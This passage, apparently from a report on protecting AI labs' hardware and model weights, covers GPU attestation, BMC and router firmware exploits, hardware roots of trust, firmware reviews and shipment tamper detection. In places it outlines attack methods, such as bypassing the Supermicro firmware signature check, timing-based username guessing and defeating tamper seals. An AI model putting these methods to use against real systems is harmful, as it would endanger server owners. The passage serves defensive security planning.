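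Ascend-CC, a design that Huawei researchers published in 2024 for the company's Ascend accelerators, does not require trust in the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues explain that the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can read, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the host's confidential virtual machine, which TEE.fail undermined. If a lab's key server relied only on the accelerator, a forged statement about the host would not help an attacker.

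The task sequence matters because an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would reveal alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial accelerators have no defense against this. But Ascend-CC still relies on the accelerator's maker for keys, firmware and circuits. It is also a research design for a Chinese chip, so an American lab could benefit only if Nvidia or another supplier adopted it.

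### Replacing cryptography that is fixed in silicon

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. The public doesn't know whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve signatures, the kind Nvidia's GPUs use.

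If they are, Nvidia and its customers can use ordinary software updates to replace much of the attestation system, including the verifier, the key server, the revocation service and the signatures on reference values. In a sample result that Intel published in June 2026, the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027, so Nvidia will need new ones soon anyway. The GPU's own certificates in the same sample expire on December 31, 9999.

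The boot ROM is much harder to replace, because it is part of the chip's circuitry and nobody can update it. If it can check only elliptic-curve signatures and an attacker learns to forge them, the GPU will accept the attacker's firmware for as long as the GPU is in use. A separate controller on the board could reject firmware that lacks a newer type of signature, if the controller's own permanent code is safe.

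A chip designer can avoid this by building two signature methods into the boot ROM from the start. The larger size of post-quantum keys and signatures is a modest obstacle. In the strongest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, while Nvidia's current method needs 96 bytes for each. The keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates would grow from about 1 kilobyte to about 36, which is trivial for a server but may be awkward for a small security processor. The fuses need little extra room, since they can store a short hash of the public key rather than the key itself.

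The device identity key also cannot be rewritten, but a lab might be able to work around this. Nvidia could supply firmware that derives a post-quantum key pair from the fused secret and the firmware's hash, much as the GPU derives its attestation key now. The lab would record the new public key while it had physical control of the GPU, and then ignore the old certificate. If an attacker later loaded forged firmware, its different hash would produce a different key, and the GPU would fail the lab's check.

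The workaround depends on details that Nvidia would have to confirm. The boot ROM must give the firmware a secret that depends on the firmware's hash, while hiding the original secret from it. The hash function must also remain secure. The lab must register its GPUs before anyone can forge the old signatures, because after that it could not be sure that genuine firmware had created the new key.

An attacker who records the encrypted traffic between a host and its GPU might decrypt it later if the method the two used to agree on keys turns out to be weak. Past signature checks don't have this problem, because a signature forged later can't undo them. Few attackers could record the traffic inside a guarded data center. The most useful precaution for a lab buying new GPUs is to ask whether the boot ROM can check a post-quantum signature, since Nvidia can't add that ability after the chip is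 made.

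## Management controllers, network cards and switches

A GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the small computer that administers the server, the cards that connect it to the network or the switches between the racks. These parts may be easier to attack than the GPU. They run large amounts of firmware, some of it with flaws that have been public for years, and they have direct access to a server's memory or its traffic. They also come from many vendors, so an attacker can look for the most careless one.

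### What a management controller can do

A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets an administrator run a server remotely. According to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, it can change startup settings, install firmware and control the server's screen and keyboard. It can also reinstall the operating system. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* notes that security software on the server can't detect what the BMC does, because the BMC works beneath the operating system. Nvidia's DGX H100 servers depend on BMCs. If every compute and switch tray in a Vera Rubin rack has one, a 100-megawatt site of these racks has about 15,000, probably running only a few different firmware versions.

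Nvidia's security researchers examined BMC firmware from AMI, an American company that supplies many server makers. Without source code, they found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks. One attack worked because the firmware checked usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one, so an attacker could tell from a slightly slower refusal that another letter was right. Finding an eight-letter lower-case name this way takes at most 208 guesses, plus repeats to average out noise, although there are about 209 billion possible names. With a valid name, the researchers could use a weakness known since 2013 to obtain a scrambled version of the password and test guesses against it on their own computers.

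The researchers used the BMC to reach the server itself. They changed its startup options through the remote screen and keyboard, and got control of the operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which lets a server start only signed software, was off on the test machine, but the researchers confirmed that the BMC could also turn it off by writing to the flash chip that holds the server's startup settings. AMI worked with them to fix the flaws.

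Compromised BMCs could shut down thousands of servers during a training run, or damage their firmware so that they never start again. They may not be able to read a model, since a confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted. Each BMC also has its own connection to the management network, one of the routes by which stolen data could leave the data center.

### The AMI login bypass

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a way to bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. When an attacker sends the BMC a web request that appears to come from a trusted address, the BMC skips the password check. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). More than a dozen server makers use MegaRAC, including HPE, Asus and ASRock, according to Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers*, though not every product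 contained the flaw. AMI released patches on March 11, and Greenbone noted that HPE and Lenovo had already issued updates. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reported that Eclypsium had found a similar bypass in the same firmware in 2023.

On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the new flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies until July 16 to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. CISA did not publicly identify the attackers or victims.

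Many data centers put their BMCs on a separate network, which keeps most outsiders away from the login page. That would not have been enough here, because the attack also works from the server itself, through an internal link to its BMC. An attacker who had taken over one server's operating system could get into its BMC, and perhaps from there into other BMCs on the management network.

### Supermicro's firmware check

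Bloomberg's report of chips added to Supermicro boards remains disputed, but flaws in the company's BMC firmware are well documented. Nvidia's researchers found the first of these flaws, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC, and can then install altered firmware that passes the signature check. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains how the attack works.

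A BMC can't verify an update by hashing the whole file, because parts of it change from server to server. The file therefore contains a table listing the position and size of each part that the signature covers. The BMC hashes those parts in order and compares the result with the signature. The table comes from the same file that the BMC is checking, so an attacker can copy a genuine part into unused space, change the table to point to the copy, and put malicious code in the original position. The BMC hashes the genuine copy, finds that the signature is valid and installs the file. When it next starts, it runs the malicious code from the original position.

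Supermicro needed three attempts to fix this. Its first patch allowed parts to sit only in approved positions. Researchers at the security company Binarly, where Ivanov works, got around it by moving all the genuine content into one approved position and labeling the whole block as the bootloader, the code that starts the BMC. They also found the same weakness in a second group of Supermicro boards. The next patches required the table to be in a fixed place and to include an entry covering that place. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how the team satisfied this rule with an entry one byte long. The third set of patches, in January 2026, blocked the method.

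One of the affected boards had a root-of-trust feature that should have caught the altered firmware, but it checked only the bootloader. When Binarly changed 512 bytes of the BMC's operating system, the altered version ran even with the feature on. The January patches also left two weaknesses. Supermicro kept the same signing key, and on that board it put the new checks in a less protected part of the firmware, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them.

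There is no public evidence that anyone has used the Supermicro flaws in a real attack. In September 2025, CISA listed no exploitation of the two flaws disclosed that month but rated their technical impact as total, according to assessments reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2025-6198* (2025).

An altered BMC image would survive most attempts to clean the server. It sits in the BMC's own flash chip, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't remove it, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* confirms that it also survives a restart of the BMC. Reinstalling the BMC's firmware may not help either, because the altered firmware handles the update and can block it while reporting that it succeeded. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malware that did this in the management controllers of HPE servers. TechRadar's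 *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) overstates the problem, because a technician can attach a programming device to the flash chip and overwrite it directly. This is easy on a single server, but repeating it on 15,000 would be very tedious.

### BlackTech and later attacks on network equipment

The best evidence that states replace firmware comes from attacks on routers. In September 2023, the NSA, the FBI, CISA and two Japanese agencies published a warning about BlackTech, *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware*. The group has been active since at least 2010 and has targeted governments, defense companies and electronics makers in East Asia, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked APT BlackTech was spotted hiding in Cisco router firmware*. BlackTech often entered a company's network through the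 router of a small foreign branch, which headquarters trusted.

BlackTech obtained administrator rights on a router and then often replaced the firmware, The Stack reported. On some Cisco models it installed an old but genuine version, altered that version while it was running so that it would accept unsigned files, and then loaded its own firmware. The new firmware contained a hidden login that the group could turn on and off by sending specially made packets. It also left the group's activity out of the router's logs, so an administrator checking the router's own list of changes would have seen a false one.

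Cisco (2023) responded that the attackers had used stolen or weak passwords, and that only older devices allowed this kind of replacement. The company had a reason to play down the problem, but a later case supports its claim about older devices. In September 2025 Cisco and British officials reported that attackers had altered the startup code of Cisco firewalls so that their malware survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco and the officials found these changes only on models without secure boot.

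In 2024 the security company Sygnia reported that Velvet Ant, another group with links to China, had used a previously unknown flaw to run malware on Cisco Nexus data-center switches. The group already had an administrator's password, but the flaw let it get beneath the switch's normal commands, to a level the owner's monitoring tools did not cover. Sygnia did not report that the group had replaced firmware, so this attack was less durable than BlackTech's.

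Less has been published about attacks on network cards. No public report describes a state hiding malware in the firmware of a data-center card. Researchers at France's cybersecurity agency did, however, take over a common Broadcom card remotely in 2010. Nvidia patched flaws in its BlueField and ConnectX networking products in July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026).

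Network cards have unusual access in an AI cluster because modern cards can save time by reading and writing GPU memory directly, without involving the host processor. A lab can encrypt data before it reaches the card, but if it uses the encryption built into many cards instead, the card handles both the unencrypted data and the keys. Using two encryptors in series, from different vendors, would avoid relying on any one device. Some switches inside AI clusters also add up intermediate results from many GPUs as they pass through. These switches have to read the numbers to add them, so the data can't be encrypted all the way from one GPU to another, and a compromised switch could return slightly wrong sums.

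### A chip that starts before the processor

The usual defense against altered firmware is a small security chip between the main processor and the flash chip that holds its firmware. The processor may be a server's CPU, its BMC or the controller on a network card. When someone turns on the power, the following happens:

1. The security chip starts first, from permanent code of its own, and holds the main processor in reset, a state in which it cannot run anything.
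2. It reads the processor's firmware from the flash chip and calculates its hash.
3. It checks the signature on the firmware, using a public key stored where the main processor can't change it.
4. If the signature is valid, it lets the processor start. Otherwise it restores a clean backup copy or keeps the machine off.
5. While the machine runs, it blocks attempts to write to protected parts of the flash chip.

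This would stop an attacker who reached the flash chip through software, and most firmware replacement of the kind BlackTech carried out. It would not have stopped the Supermicro attack if the security chip had relied on the same faulty table. It also can't detect flaws in correctly signed firmware, so firmware with the AMI login bypass would have passed every step.

Google built the Titan chip for this purpose and described it in 2017. It has published an outline of how Titan works but not the design. OpenTitan, which Google started with the British non-profit lowRISC and other partners, is a similar chip with a public design. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began producing it commercially in 2025. Microsoft's Project Cerberus, also from 2017, is mainly a specification for a separate security controller, so that several chipmakers can sell compatible versions. It also sets out how a server's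 main controller can query the security controllers on its other components.

Caliptra, by contrast, is a block of circuitry that a company builds into its own chip. Microsoft describes it as suitable for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* traces the project to Microsoft and Google, which had each wanted suppliers to build in a different root of trust. Engineers told SemiAnalysis in 2022 that both companies would eventually require Caliptra in processors, network chips and storage controllers for their data centers. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud companies are increasingly adopting it.

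| Design | Where it sits | What is public | Who makes the silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | A separate chip on Google's boards | An outline | Google's suppliers |
| OpenTitan | Usually a separate chip | Circuit design code and firmware | Nuvoton, for the first commercial version |
| Cerberus | A separate controller | Specification and firmware | Any chipmaker that adopts it |
| Caliptra | Inside a CPU, GPU or other chip | Specification, circuit design code and firmware | The fab that makes the surrounding chip |

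A separate security chip can come from a different fab than the processor it checks, so a single corrupt fab can't alter both. But it depends on exposed wires, and someone with access to the board could insert a device that shows clean firmware to the security chip and altered firmware to the processor. A security block inside the processor, such as Caliptra, has no such wires to attack, but the fab that makes the processor also makes the block, so a corrupt fab could alter both. A lab mainly worried about tampering during shipping would prefer Caliptra, while one worried about the fab would want a separate chip as well.

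CHIPS Alliance (2026), the industry group that runs the Caliptra project, explains that newer versions of Caliptra also support "streaming boot", in which a component receives its firmware over a link each time it starts. The component then doesn't need its own flash chip, which removes one place where altered firmware could survive.

### What an open design lets a buyer check

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists the specification, the firmware and the RTL as public. RTL is the code from which design software generates the circuits, and anyone can search it for backdoors or test it. A buyer can also build the firmware from source and compare its hash with the one a device reports. NCC Group, a British security company, audited Caliptra's permanent code and firmware and published its findings. None of this is possible with Nvidia's security processor, whose firmware is mostly secret.

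But a buyer can't tell from the public code whether a particular chip contains it. The chip company can modify the block before using it. It also has to connect the block to its own fuses, random number generator and debugging ports, which are usually secret, and a mistake in those connections can make a sound design insecure. For example, a debugging port left open could let an attacker read the device's identity key even if the published code is correct. The fab could also alter the block, as it could any other circuit. In *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025), the hardware researcher Mark Tehranipoor points out that someone still has to verify the layout and the finished silicon, whatever a company checks early in the design.

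An open design makes that last check more practical because examiners would know exactly which circuits to expect, but they would still need the chip company's layout of the block.

Caliptra may also reduce the dependence on Nvidia's keys. Engineers from Google and AMD prepared a talk for October 2026 on a specification that lets a data-center operator install its own identity certificates. The specification cryptographically ties a device's certificate request to its existing identity and current firmware. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra and similar designs to adopt the specification. Nvidia helps govern Caliptra and sends speakers to its events, but a lab would have to ask which Nvidia products contain Caliptra.

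### The SAFE reviews

Open-source firmware helps only if someone competent reads it, and most firmware isn't open. Big cloud companies long ran their own reviews, and smaller buyers never saw the results. A former security chief at Microsoft's cloud division recalls in IOActive (2023) that no CPU, GPU, network card or drive could go into an Azure data center until reviewers had assessed it and its firmware.

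In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, started a security review program called SAFE. The device vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, which at first consisted of Atredis, IOActive and NCC Group, according to the Open Compute Project. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) bars any reviewer that the vendor controls or that is affiliated with a seller of software exploits, and it puts new reviewers on a one-year trial. The reviewers get the source code and read it mostly by hand.

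Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe three levels of review in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. The first looks for ways to compromise a single component, such as hidden passwords or a faulty update check. The second adds the interaction between components, and the third adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply just as a chip checks a signature. In one review, their team at NCC Group quickly showed that such an attack was plausible.

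The public gets a short signed report with the hash of the reviewed firmware, the scope of the review and a brief description of each flaw with a severity score. The vendor gets a detailed report, which normally stays confidential. A buyer can compare the hash in the short report with the hash in a device's attestation. If they match, the device has reported the hash of firmware that an outsider has reviewed. But a malicious chip could report that hash while running different firmware, so *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) goes too far in arguing that combining the review with attestation removes the need to trust any single entity.

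The review doesn't give a pass or fail, and its report is published only if the vendor asks. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody did a review, or that the vendor didn't like the result. A vendor can also hold back unfixed flaws, typically for up to 90 days. These rules presumably make vendors more willing to take part, but they also mean that the published reports are not a fair sample.

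A report also covers only one version of one product. AMI completed reviews of its open-source BMC firmware in late 2024, and AMI (2025) announced another, by Tetrel Security, for a newer open-source edition. The login bypass was in a different product line. Vendors are supposed to have every production version reviewed, which is a lot of work when a BMC's firmware is one large signed file. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed recording a separate hash for each software package inside the file, so that reviewers could concentrate on the packages that had changed.

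Coverage of AI hardware is thin. AMD was one of the first companies to try the short report, for its Instinct MI300X accelerator, which competes with Nvidia's H100. Bryankel also names Intel, the Caliptra project and SK hynix (with a storage drive) as early participants. The list contains no Nvidia product.

### RAND's "particularly large gap"

RAND wrote in its 2024 requirements for SL4 that all hardware must undergo source-code auditing, and that network cards and GPUs were "a particularly large gap". Buyers can now check more than they could then. NVIDIA documents attestation for GPUs, network cards and the switch trays in its racks, and sells ConnectX-7 cards with secure boot. The H100 has passed a US government test of its cryptography at the second of four levels, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, a contractor that worked on the test.

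None of these is a source-code audit. Attestation and secure boot show that Nvidia approved the firmware, and the government test covers the part of the GPU that handles encryption. RAND's remark therefore still seems right for the Nvidia GPUs and network cards that most labs use, at least on the public evidence. Microsoft's private reviews may have closed some of the gap for Azure, but other buyers haven't seen the reports and can't rely on them.

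In January 2026 the Open Compute Project released SOLID, a list of security requirements that vendors can design for. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes a reviewer's services, SOLID requires accelerators to have a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra, and production firmware to have post-quantum signatures. It also calls for a published SAFE review. SOLID is voluntary, so it will matter only if large customers put it in their contracts. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) still lists guidance for AI hardware as work to be done.

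A frontier lab can act without waiting for the standards. Azure got its reviews by refusing to buy devices without them. A lab that orders tens of thousands of GPUs could ask Nvidia for a full SAFE review of the exact firmware it will run, including the confidential report. The lab has more bargaining power over BMCs and switches, because it can choose another supplier or insist on open-source firmware that it builds and signs itself.

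## Getting servers from factory to data center without tampering

Firmware reviews cover what a server should be running when it leaves the factory. Half a dozen companies and two customs services may then handle the server on its way to the data center, and any of them could open the crate. A lab can compare the delivered machine with a record from the factory, but most of these records only list parts, so an added spy chip could go unnoticed.

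### Who holds the crate

Suppose a contract manufacturer in Taiwan builds compute trays and flies them to Texas, where another company installs them in racks and sends them to the lab.

| Stage | Who has the equipment | Record | Chance to open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory test | Contract manufacturer | Test log, parts list | Staff open trays all day |
| Sealing | The manufacturer's packers | Packing list, seal numbers | Just before the seal goes on |
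| Truck | Trucking company | Waybill, GPS log | Stops and breaks |
| Warehouse | Freight forwarder | Receipt, inventory scans | Nights and weekends |
| Customs, at both ends | Government officers | Declaration, inspection report | Officers may open crates by law |
| Air freight | Airline and ground handlers | Air waybill, screening record | While pallets wait at either airport |
| Integration site | The company that fills the racks | Work order, new test log | Staff have to open every crate |
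| Loading dock | Data center operator | Delivery receipt, seal check | Before anyone checks the seals |

Integration is the hardest stage to protect with seals, because workers have to open the crates. A lab has to treat the integration site as a second factory, with its own inspection, parts list and seals.

Customs officers can legally cut a seal and attach a new one. If a lab accepts replacement seals as routine, an attacker can open a crate, reseal it and pass the new seal off as the result of a customs inspection. The lab should therefore confirm each inspection with the customs office. The factory should also send the seal numbers separately from the crate, since someone who replaces a seal can also replace the papers attached to the crate.

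A GPS log may reveal an unexplained stop, but an attacker can fake the location signal. Johnston and Warner (2010) report in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that their team was the first to show how easy this is.

### Trackers hidden in AI servers

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers taking restricted chips to China. The Citizen's reprint of the story, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips. Two people in the server trade said the shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

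Agents sometimes get a judge's warrant to put a tracker in a shipment and sometimes only administrative approval, and they don't always tell the seller. Dell said it was not aware of any such program. The practice is much older than AI servers. In 1985 US customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it.

The sources for the 2024 case are anonymous, and Reuters could not find out how often the authorities place trackers. The sources in the server trade who knew of the trackers did not know who had installed them or where on the route. But if the account is right, someone got inside AI servers before they reached the buyer and could have left an implant instead of a tracker. An American lab probably has little to fear from American export agents, but other governments along a route have similar powers. A lab worried about China should keep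 its shipments out of Hong Kong, a major air freight hub.

Some smugglers find the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search servers for them, and another person had seen pictures of resellers removing them. A careful search can therefore find a tracker the size of a smartphone, but nobody knows how many smaller ones the resellers missed.

### NIST's signed parts lists

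In a detailed public trial, the US standards agency NIST checked laptops and then servers against records made at the factory, as described in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022). Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel supplied the computers, and Seagate supplied disk drives. IBM, Archer and Eclypsium provided monitoring software. The NSA, whose staff have altered equipment in transit, contributed a prototype tool for checking the factory records.

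For a Dell server, the process works like this:

1. After assembly, factory software reads which parts the server contains.
2. The server's BMC creates a key pair and keeps the private key. Dell signs a certificate that ties the public key to the parts list.
3. On delivery, the buyer starts the server from a clean operating system and runs Dell's checking program.
4. The program verifies Dell's signature and makes the BMC prove that it holds the private key.
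5. It reads the parts again and reports any that are missing or different.

The check works without an internet connection, so an isolated cluster can use it. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping a new machine on a quarantined network until it passes the check.

Adding memory later would make the server fail the check, because it would no longer match its parts list. The buyer can then sign a delta certificate, which records only the change and refers back to the original. After several changes, the server has a chain of signed lists that shows who approved each change. The Trusted Computing Group (2024), the industry body that writes the standard for these certificates, designed a newer version that also ties the parts list to the firmware. The current version, dated January 2026, lets anyone issue a certificate, according to the group, so each buyer has to decide whose signatures to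 accept.

Intel's tool reads the chassis, motherboard, startup firmware, processor, memory modules, power supplies, drives and network devices. It doesn't check cables, capacitors or the wiring inside the boards. None of the project's tests involved an AI accelerator, and neither Nvidia nor the Taiwanese companies that build most AI servers took part. The standards have since expanded to include signed reference records for single components such as graphics adapters, which NSA's *TCG Component RIM* describes. A lab would have to ask its vendors whether they issue these records.

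### What the list can miss

The project included only protections that a customer can verify electronically. Its software can detect only parts that respond to queries with identifying information. If an attacker adds a chip that passively monitors a wire, the software won't detect it and the parts list will still match.

A swapped part may also go undetected if it reports the right serial number. A memory module keeps its number in a small rewritable chip, so an attacker can copy the number from the original module to the replacement. Seagate's drives are harder to imitate because each uses a secret key to sign a fresh challenge. Nvidia's GPUs do much the same during attestation, but an ordinary memory module or power supply can't.

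Much of the inventory also comes from the server's own firmware. An attacker who has altered that firmware could make it report the original list even if the server's contents have changed.

The project's tests don't show how well the check would resist such tricks. Staff gave Intel's tool the list for a different computer in one test and changed a virtual machine's simulated hardware in another. The software caught both mismatches, but nobody tested it against an implant or a part with a copied serial number. Diamond and colleagues say the project was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play a determined attacker. The parts list is therefore good evidence against careless swaps and many counterfeits, but weak evidence against tampering by a state.

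### How easily people defeat seals

A seal is meant to show that someone opened the crate, not to keep them out. A team led by Roger Johnston tested many designs at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and he later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. To defeat a seal, the testers had to open the container and reseal it, with the original seal or a fake, without the usual inspection detecting it.

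In an early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, testers defeated all 79 seal designs they examined. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that they had by then studied 244 designs in detail and defeated every one. The table covers the fastest attack on each design.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
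| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of defeating another of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Each attack needed only one practiced person with simple tools. An extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds, on average, to the time needed to defeat it. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) had already found that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

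The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The team proved only 7% of its 393 attacks in blind or double-blind tests with real users or inspectors. For about half, users saw a demonstration or heard an explanation and agreed that the attack would work. For another 34%, the team had nobody to test against and relied on its own judgment. Johnston and Warner's Argonne talk repeats these figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

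In a separate 2006 test of tamper-evident packaging, a student on the team tampered with products using simple methods, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at spotting the tampering.

Johnston estimates that 60% of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly better ways of installing and inspecting seals. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks and practice on defeated seals. A lab could train a few people to do this, which would probably help more than buying expensive seals.

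Ordinary seals also have a design flaw, because they must preserve the evidence of opening until someone inspects them, which gives an attacker time to repair or replace them. Johnston and Warner built "anti-evidence" seals that store a secret when closed and erase it when opened, so the attacker has nothing to repair. One version contains about $6 of parts. The researchers list batteries, false alarms and the handling of secrets as problems, and complain that nobody is interested in better seals.

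### Random patterns and sensing enclosures

Another method uses a pattern that is easy to photograph but hard to rebuild. Johnston and Warner propose packing beads around the object in its box. The sender photographs the beads, and the receiver takes a matching picture. When the receiver switches rapidly between the two pictures, any bead that has moved seems to jump. Glitter nail polish over a screw works on the same principle.

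One hundred visible beads in four colors can be arranged in about 10⁶⁰ ways. An attacker won't recreate the right arrangement by chance, but could photograph it and put the beads back in place by hand, so the protection comes from the time this takes. The beads also have to stay still in a moving truck, and the original photograph has to reach the lab separately from the crate.

Some small devices can detect an intrusion while it happens. IBM's 4767 security card, for example, has a fine conductive mesh around its electronics and erases its keys if someone breaks through. It holds the highest of four US government security ratings. Such meshes are expensive, difficult to manufacture and hard to extend to a whole server, which needs openings for cables and cooling. They are better suited to a small device that guards the cluster's boundary than to a rack of GPUs. A switch under the lid costs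 much less. In NIST's trial, an HP laptop locked itself when someone removed its cover. However, a switch won't detect a hole drilled elsewhere.

### Radio and electrical fingerprints

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (*Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021) tried to protect a whole server with two antennas inside its metal case. One antenna sends signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and the other measures how strongly each frequency arrives after bouncing around the interior. These measurements form a fingerprint of everything in the case, which changes when an object is added.

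The researchers recorded the fingerprint of a running Dell server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most in normal use. A robot then spent ten days repeatedly pushing a one-millimeter-thick needle 40 millimeters into the server at 117 positions. The researchers set the alarm threshold just high enough that no normal reading triggered it. Laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

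These results are promising, but the absence of false alarms means little because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it. The test also covered only one server for ten days. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a server that averages one false alarm every three or four days could go ten days without any, and at that rate 10,000 servers would produce about 3,000 a day. The 117 positions were also in the area that the antennas covered well, and the robot could reach about 50 other positions that the antennas did not cover well.

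Nobody tested the system during a real shipment, with its cold, humidity and vibration. The system would also need a battery for the whole journey, because Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as a possible break-in. A lab could instead take one reading at the factory and another on arrival, but the journey itself might change the fingerprint.

In the follow-up *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) inserted a needle 0.3 millimeters thick into a desktop computer at 250 positions. The system missed none of the insertions when it used a frequency range of 7 gigahertz, but such a wide range may break radio regulations. With a range of only 20 megahertz, it missed 77.2%. They also considered an attacker who builds a copy of the computer, works out how an intrusion would change the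 signal, and transmits a correction. To prevent this, the system randomly reconfigures a panel of 64 small reflectors, so the attacker doesn't know which signal to imitate.

Electrical fingerprints can be used to check individual circuit boards for tampering. The tester sends signals of many frequencies into a board's power wiring and measures its impedance, or resistance to alternating current. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) explains that adding, removing or replacing a component changes the result. Untampered boards also differ slightly from each other, and a buyer may have no board known to be clean for comparison. For shipping, the lab could avoid both problems by measuring each board at the factory and again on arrival, but this would not reveal an implant that was already there at the first measurement.

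### The work for 10,000 servers

If each compute tray counts as a server, 10,000 servers fill about 556 Vera Rubin racks and hold 40,000 GPUs, enough for a 100-megawatt site. The estimate below uses roughly guessed assumptions and covers the last truck journey and the checks on arrival.

| Task | Assumption | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and check the seals | Five per rack, four minutes each | 185 |
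| Escort the trucks | 70 trips, two people, 20 hours each | 2,800 |
| Run the parts-list check | Ten minutes of staff time per server | 1,667 |
| Investigate innocent mismatches | 1% of servers, four hours each | 400 |
| Open every server and compare it with photographs | Two people, 45 minutes each | 15,000 |
| Total | | About 20,000 |

This is about 11 people's work for a year. At $100 an hour it would cost $2 million, or roughly 0.1% of the price of the GPUs if each costs $40,000. Even if the true figure were five times higher, the labor would cost less than 1% of that price.

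Holding up the whole site for one week would cost almost four times as much as the inspection, because GPUs worth $1.6 billion that last four years lose about $7.7 million in value each week. The lab should therefore hire more inspectors and check the racks in batches as they arrive. A hundred people could finish in five weeks, and most of the delivered servers would be working in the meantime.

Opening a random sample of 300 servers would take about 450 hours, but an attacker who opens crates can choose to alter just a few machines. If ten of the 10,000 were altered, the sample would have only about a 26% chance of including one. Opening a server doesn't destroy it, unlike photographing a chip under an electron microscope, so the lab can check all 10,000.

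A visual check would still miss an implant under a cooling plate or between the layers of a board. Finding those would require dismantling the server or X-raying it, which the estimate doesn't include. The amount of risk the inspection removes is also hard to determine. Participants at the NIST workshop that Rekhi and colleagues describe said that companies still struggle to measure the return on supply-chain security, which makes even modest spending hard to justify to senior managers.

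### Repairs, spare parts and returns

If 5% of servers need a new part each year, a site with 10,000 servers will need about ten repairs a week. Over four years, it will receive 2,000 parts that were not in the original delivery. Each may come by courier, addressed to a known customer, with a support ticket that identifies the machine it will go into. An attacker could learn more from that ticket than from the label on a bulk shipment.

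The new signature on a repaired server's parts list may not show that the replacement parts are free of tampering. In Dell's process, a technician records the new parts with special tools, and the company then signs the updated list at its own site. The signature covers only what the tools reported, so a technician who installs a tampered part with plausible details could still get a valid list. If the lab signs its own delta certificates, its own staff could do the same unless a second person inspects the part.

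A lab can avoid many of these deliveries by buying spares with the original order, inspecting them the same way and keeping them in a locked store. Staff can then pick a spare at random, so an attacker can't predict where a particular part will go. The lab's own technicians should do the repairs, or at least watch the vendor's technicians do them. The contract should require new parts, because a refurbished one may have spent years with another customer.

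Vendors usually want faulty parts back under warranty. A storage drive may still hold model weights or passwords, so the lab should destroy it and give up the refund. Returning a GPU is less risky because its main memory loses its contents without power, but the GPU still contains a device identity key, so the lab should first remove it from the list of devices that its key server accepts. If the vendor repairs the same GPU or server and sends it back, the lab has to treat it as a new delivery, even though the serial number hasn't changed.

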